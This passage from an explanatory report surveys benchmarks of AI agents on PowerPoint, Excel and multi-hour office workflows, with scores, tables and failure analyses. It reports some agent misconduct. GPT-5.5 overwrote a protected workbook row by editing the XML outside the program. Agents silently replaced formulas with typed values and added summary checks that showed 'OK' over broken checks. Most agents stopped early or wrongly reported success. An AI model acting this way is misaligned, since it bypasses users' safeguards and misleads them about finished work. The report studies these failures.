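| Claude Opus 4.5, screen | 56% | 38% | 35% | 45% | 57% |
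| Claude Sonnet 4, screen | 55% | 42% | 17% | 42% | 53% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview, screen | 47% | 35% | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| OpenCUA-32B, screen | 40% | 25% | 11% | 28% | 42% |

OpenCUA-32B was the best of the models with downloadable weights. The same Claude model did much better on easy and medium tasks when it used code than when it used the screen. On hard tasks it did better with the screen, but only by one or two tasks out of 30, and each figure had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points between runs. Its partial score on hard tasks was still higher with code, at 61% against 48%, so the screen's lead is weak evidence that it is better for difficult work.

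The two routes also had different harnesses. The code agent had Anthropic's PowerPoint skill and was told to check every requirement and retry up to three times. The screen agent had no such checking procedure. It averaged 25.5 steps on hard tasks, so the 30-step limit probably cut some attempts short.

There were some tasks that at least one screen agent could do but the code agent struggled with:

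- adding a link from the word "HSC" to slide 1
- applying a new design theme while keeping the greenish colours
- inserting a SmartArt graphic of the accounting equation (assets = capital + liabilities)

The usual file libraries support these features poorly or not at all, as with animation in OfficeEval.

### Newer models on PPTArena

The models in Gandhi and colleagues' study are now about a year old. *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark, with 100 presentations and more than 1,300 edits, and its leaderboard includes much newer models. Many cases involve several slides. In one, the agent has to move text from boxes on slide 2 into the speaker notes of the correct slides and then delete slide 2.

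Two vision-model judges score each result from 0 to 5. One compares descriptions of the files' structure to rate how well the agent followed the instructions. The other rates visual quality from screenshots. Both can compare the result with a human-edited version. The PPTArena leaderboard converts the ratings to a 100-point scale. It uses GPT-6.2 Sol as the judge for the systems below.

| System | Instructions | Visual quality | Overall |
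|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity with Gemini 4 Neon | 79.0 | 66.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 78.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra | 76.2 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 73.4 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 72.2 | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.7 Code | 53.2 | 40.4 | 46.8 |

The top three results are from November. These numbers are average ratings, not pass rates. Gemini 4 Neon leads Opus 5.5 by 11 rating points out of a possible 1,000, which could easily be chance. All six systems did worse on visual quality than on following instructions. But between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, visual quality improved by 11.2 points and instruction following by 6.0.

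The leaderboard also includes agents that work through the screen in its results for a set of 25 mostly difficult cases. Claude scored 58.4 as a computer-use agent, close to the 57.2 of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, but ChatGPT's agent scored only 40.0. The leaderboard doesn't list which Claude model the computer-use agent ran on, so this isn't a clean comparison between working through the screen and working through code.

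Ofengenden and colleagues compared two ways of using code with their own agent, PPTPilot. It scored 0.95 out of 5 for following instructions when it could only edit XML and 2.06 when it could only use python-pptx. Choosing between them for each request raised the score to 2.36, and reviewing and repairing the result raised it to 2.84. XML gives precise control over themes and masters but is hard to edit correctly across many slides.

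### Long presentations and unrequested changes

*EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) grades agents mostly by rules instead of using a model as a judge. The benchmark has 183 tasks on 28 presentations. For every slide that needs editing, the researchers marked which objects must change, which may change and which must stay the same. For example, an agent asked to change the font of all body text can change the footnotes or leave them alone. Rules alone decide 157 of the tasks, and a model helps to judge the other 26.

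A task passes only if every slide that needed editing is right and nothing else has changed. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 passed 73.8% of tasks. It passed 84.0% of tasks on presentations of 11 to 30 slides but 56.2% on longer ones. Sonnet 5 at least partly followed the request on 97.8% of the slides it was supposed to edit, but 81.5% of those slides were completely right and free of damage.

Kim and colleagues' own system limits the model to 37 editing tools and checks each edit for missed or unwanted changes. With Sonnet 5, it passed 74.3% of all tasks, about the same as Claude Code. On the long presentations, it passed 66.7% of the 48 tasks, five more tasks than Claude Code, but each system had only one run. Using separate agents to choose the objects and edit them also seems to help. With a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, the full system changed nine slides it should have left alone, compared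 with 98 when one agent did both jobs.

The rules can't detect text that overflows or overlaps, so an agent can pass every rule and still introduce a visual defect. Kim and colleagues therefore separately checked 3,149 slides whose appearance had changed and found new visual defects on 116 of them (3.7%).

### Redrawing a diagram

Visual problems are more common when an agent builds a slide from scratch. *PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents pictures of 500 diagrams from scientific papers to rebuild as editable slides. A slide scores zero if the file is invalid, if large parts are illegible or if the diagram's meaning has changed, which can happen with just one reversed arrow. Slides that pass these tests lose points for errors in layout, text and graphics.

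GPT-6 Astra scored 77.3 out of 100, Kimi K3 67.8 and Claude Opus 5 35.9, each at its best setting. The median of the 36 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort was 24.4. Most of the difference in scores comes from how often the models passed the pass-or-fail tests. Astra passed them on 80.8% of the diagrams and averaged 95.7 on those, while Opus 5 passed on 43.6% and averaged 82.4. More reasoning didn't always help. Astra's score fell to 68.8 at maximum reasoning effort.

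Among the slides that passed, problems with text accounted for 53% of the lost points, and the biggest cause was text that wrapped onto an extra line. An agent that inspects only the file can miss this, because line breaks are set when a program displays the slide. Wang and colleagues found that agents that inspected their work more often tended to score higher.

An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *PPTBench* (2025), found similar layout problems in older models, including misaligned and overlapping elements.

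### Why design quality is hard to score

People often disagree about what is wrong with a slide, so a judge model can't agree closely with all of them. *SlideAudit* (2025) lists 27 design flaws, from low contrast to a cluttered layout. Three people with design or slide-making experience examined each of 2,400 slides, after training and a quiz on the obvious flaws. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

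Specific questions help automatic methods rank presentations more as people do. In *PresentBench*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank sets of five AI-made presentations and compared their rankings with those of several automatic methods. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Compared with people's rankings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Other people's rankings | 0.664 |
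| A model answering a detailed yes-or-no checklist | 0.532 |
| A model rating presentations from 1 to 5 | 0.303 |
| A model ranking the presentations directly | 0.258 |

Matching people's preferences isn't always the right goal, though, because a judge that does so could reward an attractive slide with a wrong number on it. The checklist's correlation with people's rankings rose to 0.673 when the researchers removed the questions about whether the content was faithful to the source documents. People typically spent about three minutes ranking five presentations, too little time to check the facts.

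### What vision models see on a slide

Vision models miss details that matter for formatting. *VLM-SlideEval* (Kang, Bao and Goswami, 2025) tested five models on slide images, and the best identified only 42% of font families correctly. The models were also barely better than chance at putting shuffled slides back in order, so they may be poor judges of whether a presentation tells a coherent story.

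The researchers also made slides progressively worse and asked the models to rate them. For layout and style, ratings on a five-point scale followed the damage more consistently than ratings on a 100-point scale. This is partly because equal ratings for two levels of damage counted as consistent, and a five-point scale produces more ties. Even so, the 100-point scale tracked the severity of the damage better only for text, not for layout or style.

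Vision models are more useful for finding a specific defect. In *ReDeck* (2026), a judge model detected 78% of the slides that had overlapping elements and cleared 88% of those that didn't. Two people agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026) found that when the task was to rebuild a slide from a picture, a model chose the same winner as people 96% of the time. Agreement was weaker for restyling, where taste matters more.

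PPTArena shows how much a judge's set-up can affect the score. PPTPilot scored 4.26 out of 5 for visual quality when one judge saw all the evidence, but 2.40 when separate judges rated instruction-following and appearance. Ofengenden and colleagues consider the single judge too lenient. The separate judges' visual ratings correlate strongly with those of 25 experts (0.81), but they may be too harsh. The experts gave PPTPilot 3.81 on a sample of cases, while the judges' average on the full benchmark was 2.69. Although the cases differ, the leaderboard is probably more reliable for ranking systems than for predicting how good a slide will look to a user.

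Judge models can also misread images. In one PPT-Eval task, an annotator added emojis next to the social classes listed on a slide and considered the task perfectly done. The rubric score was 0.5 because the judge model marked down the emojis' placement and mistook a farmer for a king, which it labeled a contradictory symbol for a classless society.

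## How well do agents work in Excel?

The best agents get more than 90% of tasks right on one set of everyday Excel tasks. On a test of building financial models from scratch, the best agent passes only 16% of the tasks. The second test is much harder and also checks things the first doesn't, such as whether the workbook still works after someone changes a date or a price.

### How a correct number can hide a broken workbook

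A typed total, like the 15 in the earlier example, can also make other cells wrong if they depend on it. Suppose a sheet has a commission rate of 10% in B1 and three months' sales of 400, 500 and 600 in B2 to B4. B6 and B7 already contain formulas, and a user asks an agent to fill in the total in B5. The agent adds up the sales itself and types the answer. Later, someone corrects the March sales in B4 from 600 to 900.

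| Cell | Correct entry | Agent's entry | Both show at first | Correct result after the change | Agent's result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, total | `=SUM(B2:B4)` | `1500` | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| B6, commission | `=B5*B1` | `=B5*B1` | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| B7, remainder | `=B5-B6` | `=B5-B6` | 1,350 | 1,620 | 1,350 |

A checker that compares values would pass the agent's sheet, because all three numbers are right when the agent finishes. After the change, all three are wrong, even though the formulas in B6 and B7 are correct. In a workbook with twenty linked sheets, the wrong number may appear far from the cell that caused it.

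A formula can have the same fault. `=SUM(B2:B3)+600` also gives 1,500 at first and doesn't change when the March figure does, so checking that B5 contains a formula isn't enough. A better test is to change an input, recalculate the workbook and check the results again.

### Questions from Excel forums

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 912 questions that people posted on four Excel forums, along with their workbooks. For example, one person wanted to extract part of the text from each cell in a column. The questions average 86 words, partly because people describe what they have already tried. More than a third of the workbooks have several tables on one sheet, and many tables have incomplete or missing headers.

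For most questions, annotators made two more versions of the workbook with different data, including edge cases such as an empty cell where there should be a zero. A model writes one solution in Python, and the testers run it on every version. A solution that works on two of three versions earns a partial score of 67% but fails under strict completion, which requires it to work on all three.

This method catches a script that writes 1500 into B5, because the sales differ in the other versions. But a script that adds up the sales in Python and writes the result will pass, because it gets the right number every time, even though it leaves no formula in B5.

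In 2024, GPT-4o had a partial score of 18.4% and a strict completion rate of 15.0%. Excel experts, who had to write formulas or macros, had a partial score of 71.3% and a strict completion rate of 62.0% on a sample of 50 questions.

Ma and colleagues also tried SheetCopilot, an early spreadsheet agent from 2023 that turned plain-language instructions into spreadsheet commands. Its own benchmark had 221 tasks, which were written with the help of a language model and mostly used workbooks with a single tidy table. On a sample of about 50 of the forum questions, SheetCopilot with GPT-4 scored 14% and Copilot in Excel scored 20%, a difference of only about three questions.

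Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025) reported that its own Excel agent led the leaderboard with 59.25%, followed by Copilot in Excel with 57.2%. By June 2026, the top score on all 912 questions was 70.48%, according to Ma and colleagues' project site, which calls this overall accuracy. The best agent has passed the experts' 62.0% if that means strict completion, but is about level with the experts if it means the partial score.

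Some companies now report scores on a different set of 400 tasks, called Verified. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 370 of its agent's answers as correct, 19 as debatable and 11 as wrong. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports 91.25%, or five fewer correct answers, for an agent from GRID that uses Claude Sonnet 5. GRID's agent has software that calculates formulas, so it can see the results before it finishes.

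### Completing and repairing business workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks, with an average of 12 sheets per workbook and 594 cells to change. Experts created the tasks by removing parts of finished workbooks or adding errors to them. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, getting 34.9% of all tasks fully right.

| Type of task | Tasks | Cells right | Tasks fully right |
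|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 97 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 100 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 100 | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making charts | 24 | not scored | 62.5% |

Except for charts, a task counts as fully right only if every cell matches the reference, including the cells the agent should have left alone. In the financial models, the agent has to change about 1,165 cells on average, so getting 90% of them right still leaves more than 100 wrong. These could all come from a few mistakes, because one wrong cell affects every cell that depends on it.

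The instructions for the repair tasks don't give the location or type of the errors. Opus 4.6 corrected 86.6% of the affected cells when the problem was a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 18.4% when formulas showed an error such as `#REF!`, which means the formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. These errors are easy to see, but their cause is often on another sheet.

An automated analysis of Opus's failures found that it mainly examined too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells. In one banking model, Opus used textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but its cell references didn't match the row layout. It got only 4.1% of the cells right.

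All eight models date from early 2026 or before, so current models would probably score higher.

### Finance work from real company files

*Finch* (2025) tests agents on the untidy files that companies actually use. Much of its material comes from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 and whose emails and spreadsheets later became public. The researchers looked for emails that described a job and had workbooks attached, and compared successive versions of workbooks to work out what someone had been doing. Most of the 172 jobs they collected combine several tasks, such as importing data, calculating figures and making a chart.

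People judged whether each job was complete and free of serious errors or unrequested changes. GPT-5.1 Pro in ChatGPT passed 38.4% of the jobs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's app passed 25.0%. GPT-5.1 Pro passed 48.6% of the jobs with a single task, but only one of the 18 jobs with four or more tasks.

The researchers sorted Sonnet 4.5's failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
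| Wrong formula logic | 35% |
| Data from the wrong place | 25% |
| Faulty code | 25% |
| Misunderstood task | 10% |
| Poor formatting, charts or reports | 5% |

The 5% figure may understate formatting errors, because only the first clear error in each job was recorded and agents often format a sheet after doing the calculations.

Agents made many formula errors because they looked at the values in a sheet and ignored the formulas. In one energy-pricing sheet, a column's heading suggests a daily figure, but its formula shows that it represents a 55-day payment schedule. An agent that relies on the heading will misuse the column in later calculations.

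### Building financial models from scratch

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding Excel test of 2026. More than 20 agents had to build 101 financial models, such as company valuations and loan schedules, from workbooks that contained only data, assumptions, instructions and questions. The researchers estimate that the longest model would take an experienced modeller 33 hours.

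To pass a task, an agent must answer every question about the results correctly and meet nearly all of up to 125 other criteria, such as labelling units and keeping assumptions in one place. The agents received a style guide but not the criteria. Codex with GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 16% of the tasks.

Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest. Experts graded 12 of the workbooks by hand and found that the AI judge missed 11% of the faults but reported a fault in only 2% of the cases where there was none. The true share of acceptable workbooks may therefore be below 16%. There is no human baseline, so it is unclear how many professionals would pass.

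Agents did better on the numbers alone. The best agent answered every question correctly 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. The table shows the causes of wrong answers across all agents.

| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
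| Failed delivery | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistakes in building the model | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers exceed 100% |

The first two causes account for 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures. These agents usually build a working model, but it sometimes represents something other than what was requested.

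One task is to forecast a company's daily finances over ten years and answer 130 questions. Some costs average $100 a day, or $700 a week, but arise only on weekdays. The forecast therefore has to include $140 for each weekday, because $100 would add up to only $500 a week. Seven agents also gave a balance of $933.6 million in answer to a question about how much cash had moved. The correct answer was $26.4 million.

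Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly, but it still failed the task. It had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year period in the model, and the workbook broke when important inputs changed substantially. Hard-coding these values is the same mistake as typing the total in B5, but on a much larger scale.

Other tests also cover financial models. *MBABench* (2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, took some of its tasks from ModelOff, a former world championship in financial modelling. *BankerToolBench* (2026), developed with 502 investment bankers, asks for Excel models together with presentations and reports. A major problem is contradictions between these files, such as a slide that shows a different profit from the workbook.

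### Editing the file or operating Excel

Most of these results come from agents that edit workbooks with code. Only ProSoftArena's results come entirely from agents that use a mouse and keyboard to work in Excel and other programs.

| Test | How the agents worked |
|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (2024 tests) | Python code; two spreadsheet agents tested by hand |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Code; four spreadsheet products tested by hand on 30 tasks |
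| Finch | ChatGPT and Claude apps that return finished files; models that write code |
| MBABench-2.0 | Code, the makers' own apps, and add-ins inside Excel |
| ProSoftArena | Mouse and keyboard |

*ProSoftArena* (Ai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 456 tasks in 13 professional programs. One of the simpler Excel tasks, adding slicers (clickable filters) for regions and sales, takes a person five steps and about 30 seconds. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks requiring a series of operations in one program, and none of those involving several programs.

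In the *ProSoftArena* preprint, which has 436 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 74.4% of single-operation business tasks and 53.2% of longer ones, compared with 45.9% and 24.4% across all fields. But the business category combines Excel with R, a statistics program in which agents can type scripts. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to R, so the results for Excel alone may be lower.

Some failures were very basic. In one example from the *ProSoftArena* supplement, GPT-5 had to insert a row at the top of a sheet, delete column A and save the file, which a script could do in a few lines. It inserted the row but didn't detect that this had worked, and kept inserting rows until it ran out of steps.

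Agents that work inside Excel through an add-in haven't clearly done better than agents that use code, even though Excel recalculates the workbook for them. On the 30 tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2, Claude for Excel scored highest of the four products, at 15.4%, but didn't beat the best models using code. Poeltl and colleagues found that workbooks made by Excel add-ins were harder to review than those made by the same models in the model makers' own apps. The add-ins more often left out the sources of assumptions and notes explaining the formulas.

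Code also did well on the Excel exam tasks in OfficeEval, which have detailed instructions.

### Typical faults in agents' workbooks

**Hard-coded numbers.** Finch's human graders sometimes passed workbooks in which an agent had replaced formulas with fixed values without saying so, but the AI judge caught the change. The researchers don't report how often this happened. The instructions in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of 24 agents that build valuation models, require every forecast to be a live formula, "never a value computed in Python and written as a number".

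Agents often hard-code dates and durations. On the daily forecasting task in MBABench-2.0, 11 of the 14 agents that used code, apps or add-ins tied their spreadsheet model to a fixed period. Agents also struggle to repair hard-coded numbers already in a workbook. In SpreadsheetBench 2, Opus 4.6 corrected 39.5% of the affected cells.

**Wrong ranges and cells.** In Finch, 25% of failures involved data from the wrong place, including formulas that covered the wrong rows or columns. Being off by one row can be enough to cause a failure, especially if a script repeats the mistake on many sheets. Writing to the wrong place can also destroy information. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in the purchase-order workbook.

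Models can misread tables. In SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4o scored 21.1% on sheets with one table and 13.7% on sheets with several. In one task, it had to colour cells by looking them up in a second table. It mixed up the columns on its first attempt and highlighted a "green" item in yellow, then ignored everything after the tenth row of the lookup table on its second. Current models may handle sheets with several tables much better, but the newer results don't include separate scores for them.

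**Lost formatting** is harder to quantify because Finch combines formatting with charts and reports, and SpreadsheetBench was designed around cell values. Comparing cell values would also miss any shapes that openpyxl had dropped.

**Untested formulas.** Some workbooks in MBABench-2.0 showed `#NAME?` errors as soon as Excel recalculated them, which means Excel didn't recognise something in the formula. Agents often include checks of their own, but these can be useless. In one workbook, Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it was between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

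Grok 4.6 added a cell that was supposed to summarise all the checks in its workbook:

```
=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")
```

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL". It doesn't count a broken check that shows `#VALUE!`, so the summary can still show "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks, from several agents, whose summary cell showed "OK" even though some checks were broken.

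## What happens in workflows that take hours and cross applications?

Most of the Excel tests above give the agent a workbook and a full set of instructions. In an office, the figures may be in an email, the rules in a policy document, and an exception to the rules in a chat message that arrives an hour later. *OSWORLD 2.0* tests agents on 108 tasks of this kind. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them and had a partial score of 54.8%. Anthropic has since reported 41.7% and 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, on a revised version of the tasks.

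### What the tasks involve

A skilled person would need an estimated median of about 1.6 hours per task, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Two annotators each estimated a range, such as 2–5 hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Two people also worked through every task to check that it was possible, but the paper doesn't report a human baseline, so it is unclear how often a careful person would pass every check.

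A small team, trained for the project, wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from tutorials, manuals and the software itself, and took ideas from online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but were expensive, so only a few tasks came from them.

About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or websites. The researchers built 31 websites for the test, including an email service (MailHub), a team chat (TeamChat) and a bank (VaultBank). Every agent therefore starts with the same messages and records, and redesigns of real websites can't break these parts of a task.

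| Program or website | Tasks that require it |
|---|---|
| Web browser | 62 |
| MailHub | 14 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 13 |
| WPS Presentation | 12 |
| TeamChat | 11 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 10 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 5 |
| WPS Spreadsheet | 2 |

At most 42 of the 108 tasks require a word processor, spreadsheet or presentation program, and none requires Microsoft Office. Many of the others involve video editing, 3D design or scientific software. The paper has no separate score for office work, so an agent's overall score is only a rough guide to how well it would handle a report or a budget.

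Document preparation still has the largest share of the benchmark's estimated economic value, at 23.8%. Software and databases account for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. The researchers matched each task to a group of occupations by keywords and program names, then used the wages paid in those occupations to estimate value. The percentages are therefore shares of wages, not of the number of tasks.

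Each task has about 27 checks on average. They examine the final state of the files and websites, so the agent can work in any order. Scripts run most of the checks. A model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments account for 11.5% of the total score. Separate safety checks test for side effects such as leaked passwords.

In six tasks, the agent should notice that something is missing and ask about it. A language model plays the user and answers only from the facts that the test gives it. In one task, a student is applying for a document needed for a US visa, but the student's bank certificate shows $12,000 and the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and submitted the application once it had one. It lost some credit only because the checker compared answers incorrectly. Weaker agents submitted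 incomplete applications without asking.

### A purchase order with changing rules

In ten of the 108 tasks, new messages arrive while the agent is working. One is the purchase-order task mentioned earlier, in which the user is an accountant preparing the month's orders. The workbook already contains each team's requests. The manager has posted the rules, including budget limits, permitted vendors and several exceptions, in a TeamChat channel and has clarified some requests in direct messages. The agent has to work out which purchases to approve and add them to the order form.

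Several messages change the rules during the task. One reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. A later one corrects two errors, raising the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved hardware vendor to CenTech Solutions. A late approval also allows a colleague named Emily to buy Salesforce, a customer database.

If the agent has already rejected a $1,500 laptop as too expensive and approved a $600 monitor from the old vendor, it has to reconsider both decisions after the correction. An agent that read the channel only at the start could apply the original rules perfectly and still submit the wrong orders.

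GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly. The form had a protected row that the agent was supposed to leave alone, and approved purchases belonged in new rows. In simplified form, a correct result might look like this:

```
<row r="2"> ... protected row ... </row>
<row r="3"> ... first approved purchase ... </row>
```

GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row instead of starting a new one. Locking the row in the spreadsheet program wouldn't have prevented this, because the program enforces the lock and GPT-5.5 made the edit outside the program.

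Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed Emily's approval. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes and also copied rejected requests into its log.

Emily would probably notice that her software hadn't arrived, and the accountant could add the order. The overwritten row might be harder to fix, because the accountant would have to notice the change and find an older copy of the workbook.

### The first results

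The agents in the June tests worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps per task. Some could request several actions in one step, while others had to wait for a new screenshot after each action. All the models in the table used their highest reasoning setting, except Qwen 3.7-Plus, which ran with reasoning off.

| Model | Actions per step | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
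| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Opus 4.8 passes about 83% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld. On these longer tasks, it earned more than half the credit but usually left something wrong or unfinished.

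Strict completion can differ even when partial scores are nearly the same. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus finished about six more tasks when it could take several actions per step. Opus 4.7's own strict completion rose by about four percentage points when it was allowed several actions, while its partial score barely changed. With only 108 tasks, that rise could be chance.

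The step limit matters too. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores at three limits:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

GPT-5.5 looks more than twice as good as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but the two are level at 500. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the last 200 steps, so more steps probably wouldn't have helped it much.

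### How success falls with length

The researchers divided the tasks into five groups by estimated human time. The table shows strict completion for the four models in this analysis.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
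| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163–360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four completed any of the 17 longest tasks. The true success rate could still be above zero, since an agent with a 10% success rate on such tasks would have about a 17% chance of failing all 17 (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). The analysis also leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model in the study.

Agents also struggle with many short tasks. The researchers called a task hard for agents if its average partial score across five models was below 30%, and easy if it was above 70%. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. Of those that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard and 11% were easy. Some of these short tasks involve dealing with a moving pop-up or checking an edited video, which people find simple.

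### Five kinds of failure

According to the researchers, agents could usually click and write code well enough but failed for other reasons. They describe five kinds of failure, which often overlap.

The first is missing information. An agent may forget a file name the user asked for, overlook a message or carry on without evidence it needs. In the purchase-order task, agents treated incoming messages as irrelevant instead of updating their decisions.

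Agents also act too late when the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, as with the drifting pop-up on the hotel site. This is probably a smaller problem in office work, because a document usually doesn't change while the agent is choosing its next action.

The third kind involves specialised files. In one WPS task, the agent had to follow a video tutorial and animate objects with Morph, a transition that moves and reshapes an object between slides. GPT-5.5 identified the right features but produced a series of still pictures instead of editable objects. Opus 4.7 worked manually in WPS and also produced approximate pictures. Such a result may look right but be useless to someone who needs to edit it, like a spreadsheet total typed as a number instead of calculated with a formula.

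The fourth is failing to check the result or to correct a known mistake. In the expense claim described earlier, the agent compared the receipts with the bank records but still submitted a claim with errors. Agents left most tasks incomplete, yet they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from problems and repairing mistakes. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

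Finally, agents often keep facts only in a condensed record of their own reasoning, so a detail from step 20 may be gone by step 400. In the expense claim, the agent's figures for the daily allowances were no longer exact by the time it submitted the form.

OpenAI has tried to address two of these problems in newer products. It says GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during long jobs in Codex and search earlier parts of its work, and that the model takes in new requirements without dropping the original task. Its announcement includes no test of how much the notes help on long office jobs.

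The researchers count some related behaviours, but not how often each of the five kinds occurred. GPT-5.5 assigned the labels and people checked them. One task can have several labels.

| Behaviour, out of 108 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with something wrong | 92 | 91 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | 90 | 86 |
| Lost track of the goal or a constraint | 52 | 58 |
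| Possible mismatch between the result and the scoring | 46 | 43 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 |

GPT-5.5 usually stopped by itself with the work unfinished or not properly checked. It almost never ran out of steps. A user who relied on its closing message would often think the job was finished when it wasn't.

The fourth row suggests that some failures were partly due to the tests. In about 40% of tasks, the labels indicate a possible problem with the test, such as an expired session or a checker that recorded something different from what the agent had done. The checker was not necessarily wrong in all of those cases, but fixing such problems could raise scores without any improvement in the models.

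The paper also tags each task with the challenges it contains. The next table gives partial scores for tasks with each tag.

| Challenge | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Precise visual work | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Finding information the instruction leaves out | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
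| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D objects | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Following a tutorial or template | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Responding to new messages | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Asking the user | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| Acting on a moving screen | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |

The researchers conclude that agents are weakest at finding unstated information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts and responding to changes, but the scores don't clearly support this. Both models averaged 49.5% overall and did slightly better on tasks with many items to track. They did much worse on tasks with a tutorial or template, such as making new slides match the rest of a presentation.

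The conclusion rests partly on a separate review of whether the agent reached each challenge in the trajectories and failed because of it. This helps because an agent can lose points for unrelated reasons or avoid a challenge. For example, GPT-5.5's high score on moving screens comes partly from tasks in which it used code to get around the screen.

### Scores since June

Yutori noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June. Most newer scores come from the models' makers, who tested their models under different conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the three results on the revised August tasks. The scores for Gemini and Muse Spark come from a tracker run by the company Steel, which collects the makers' results.

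| Model | Strict | Partial | Tasks | Model used as grader | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All, June release | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The benchmark's researchers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | All, August release with extra fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | All, August release with extra fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, average of five runs |
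| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | All, August release with extra fixes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, average of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks | Not given | OpenAI, best reasoning setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not given | 70.2% | August release, offline tasks | Not given | The benchmark's researchers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | August release, offline tasks | Not given | Google, best of three runs |
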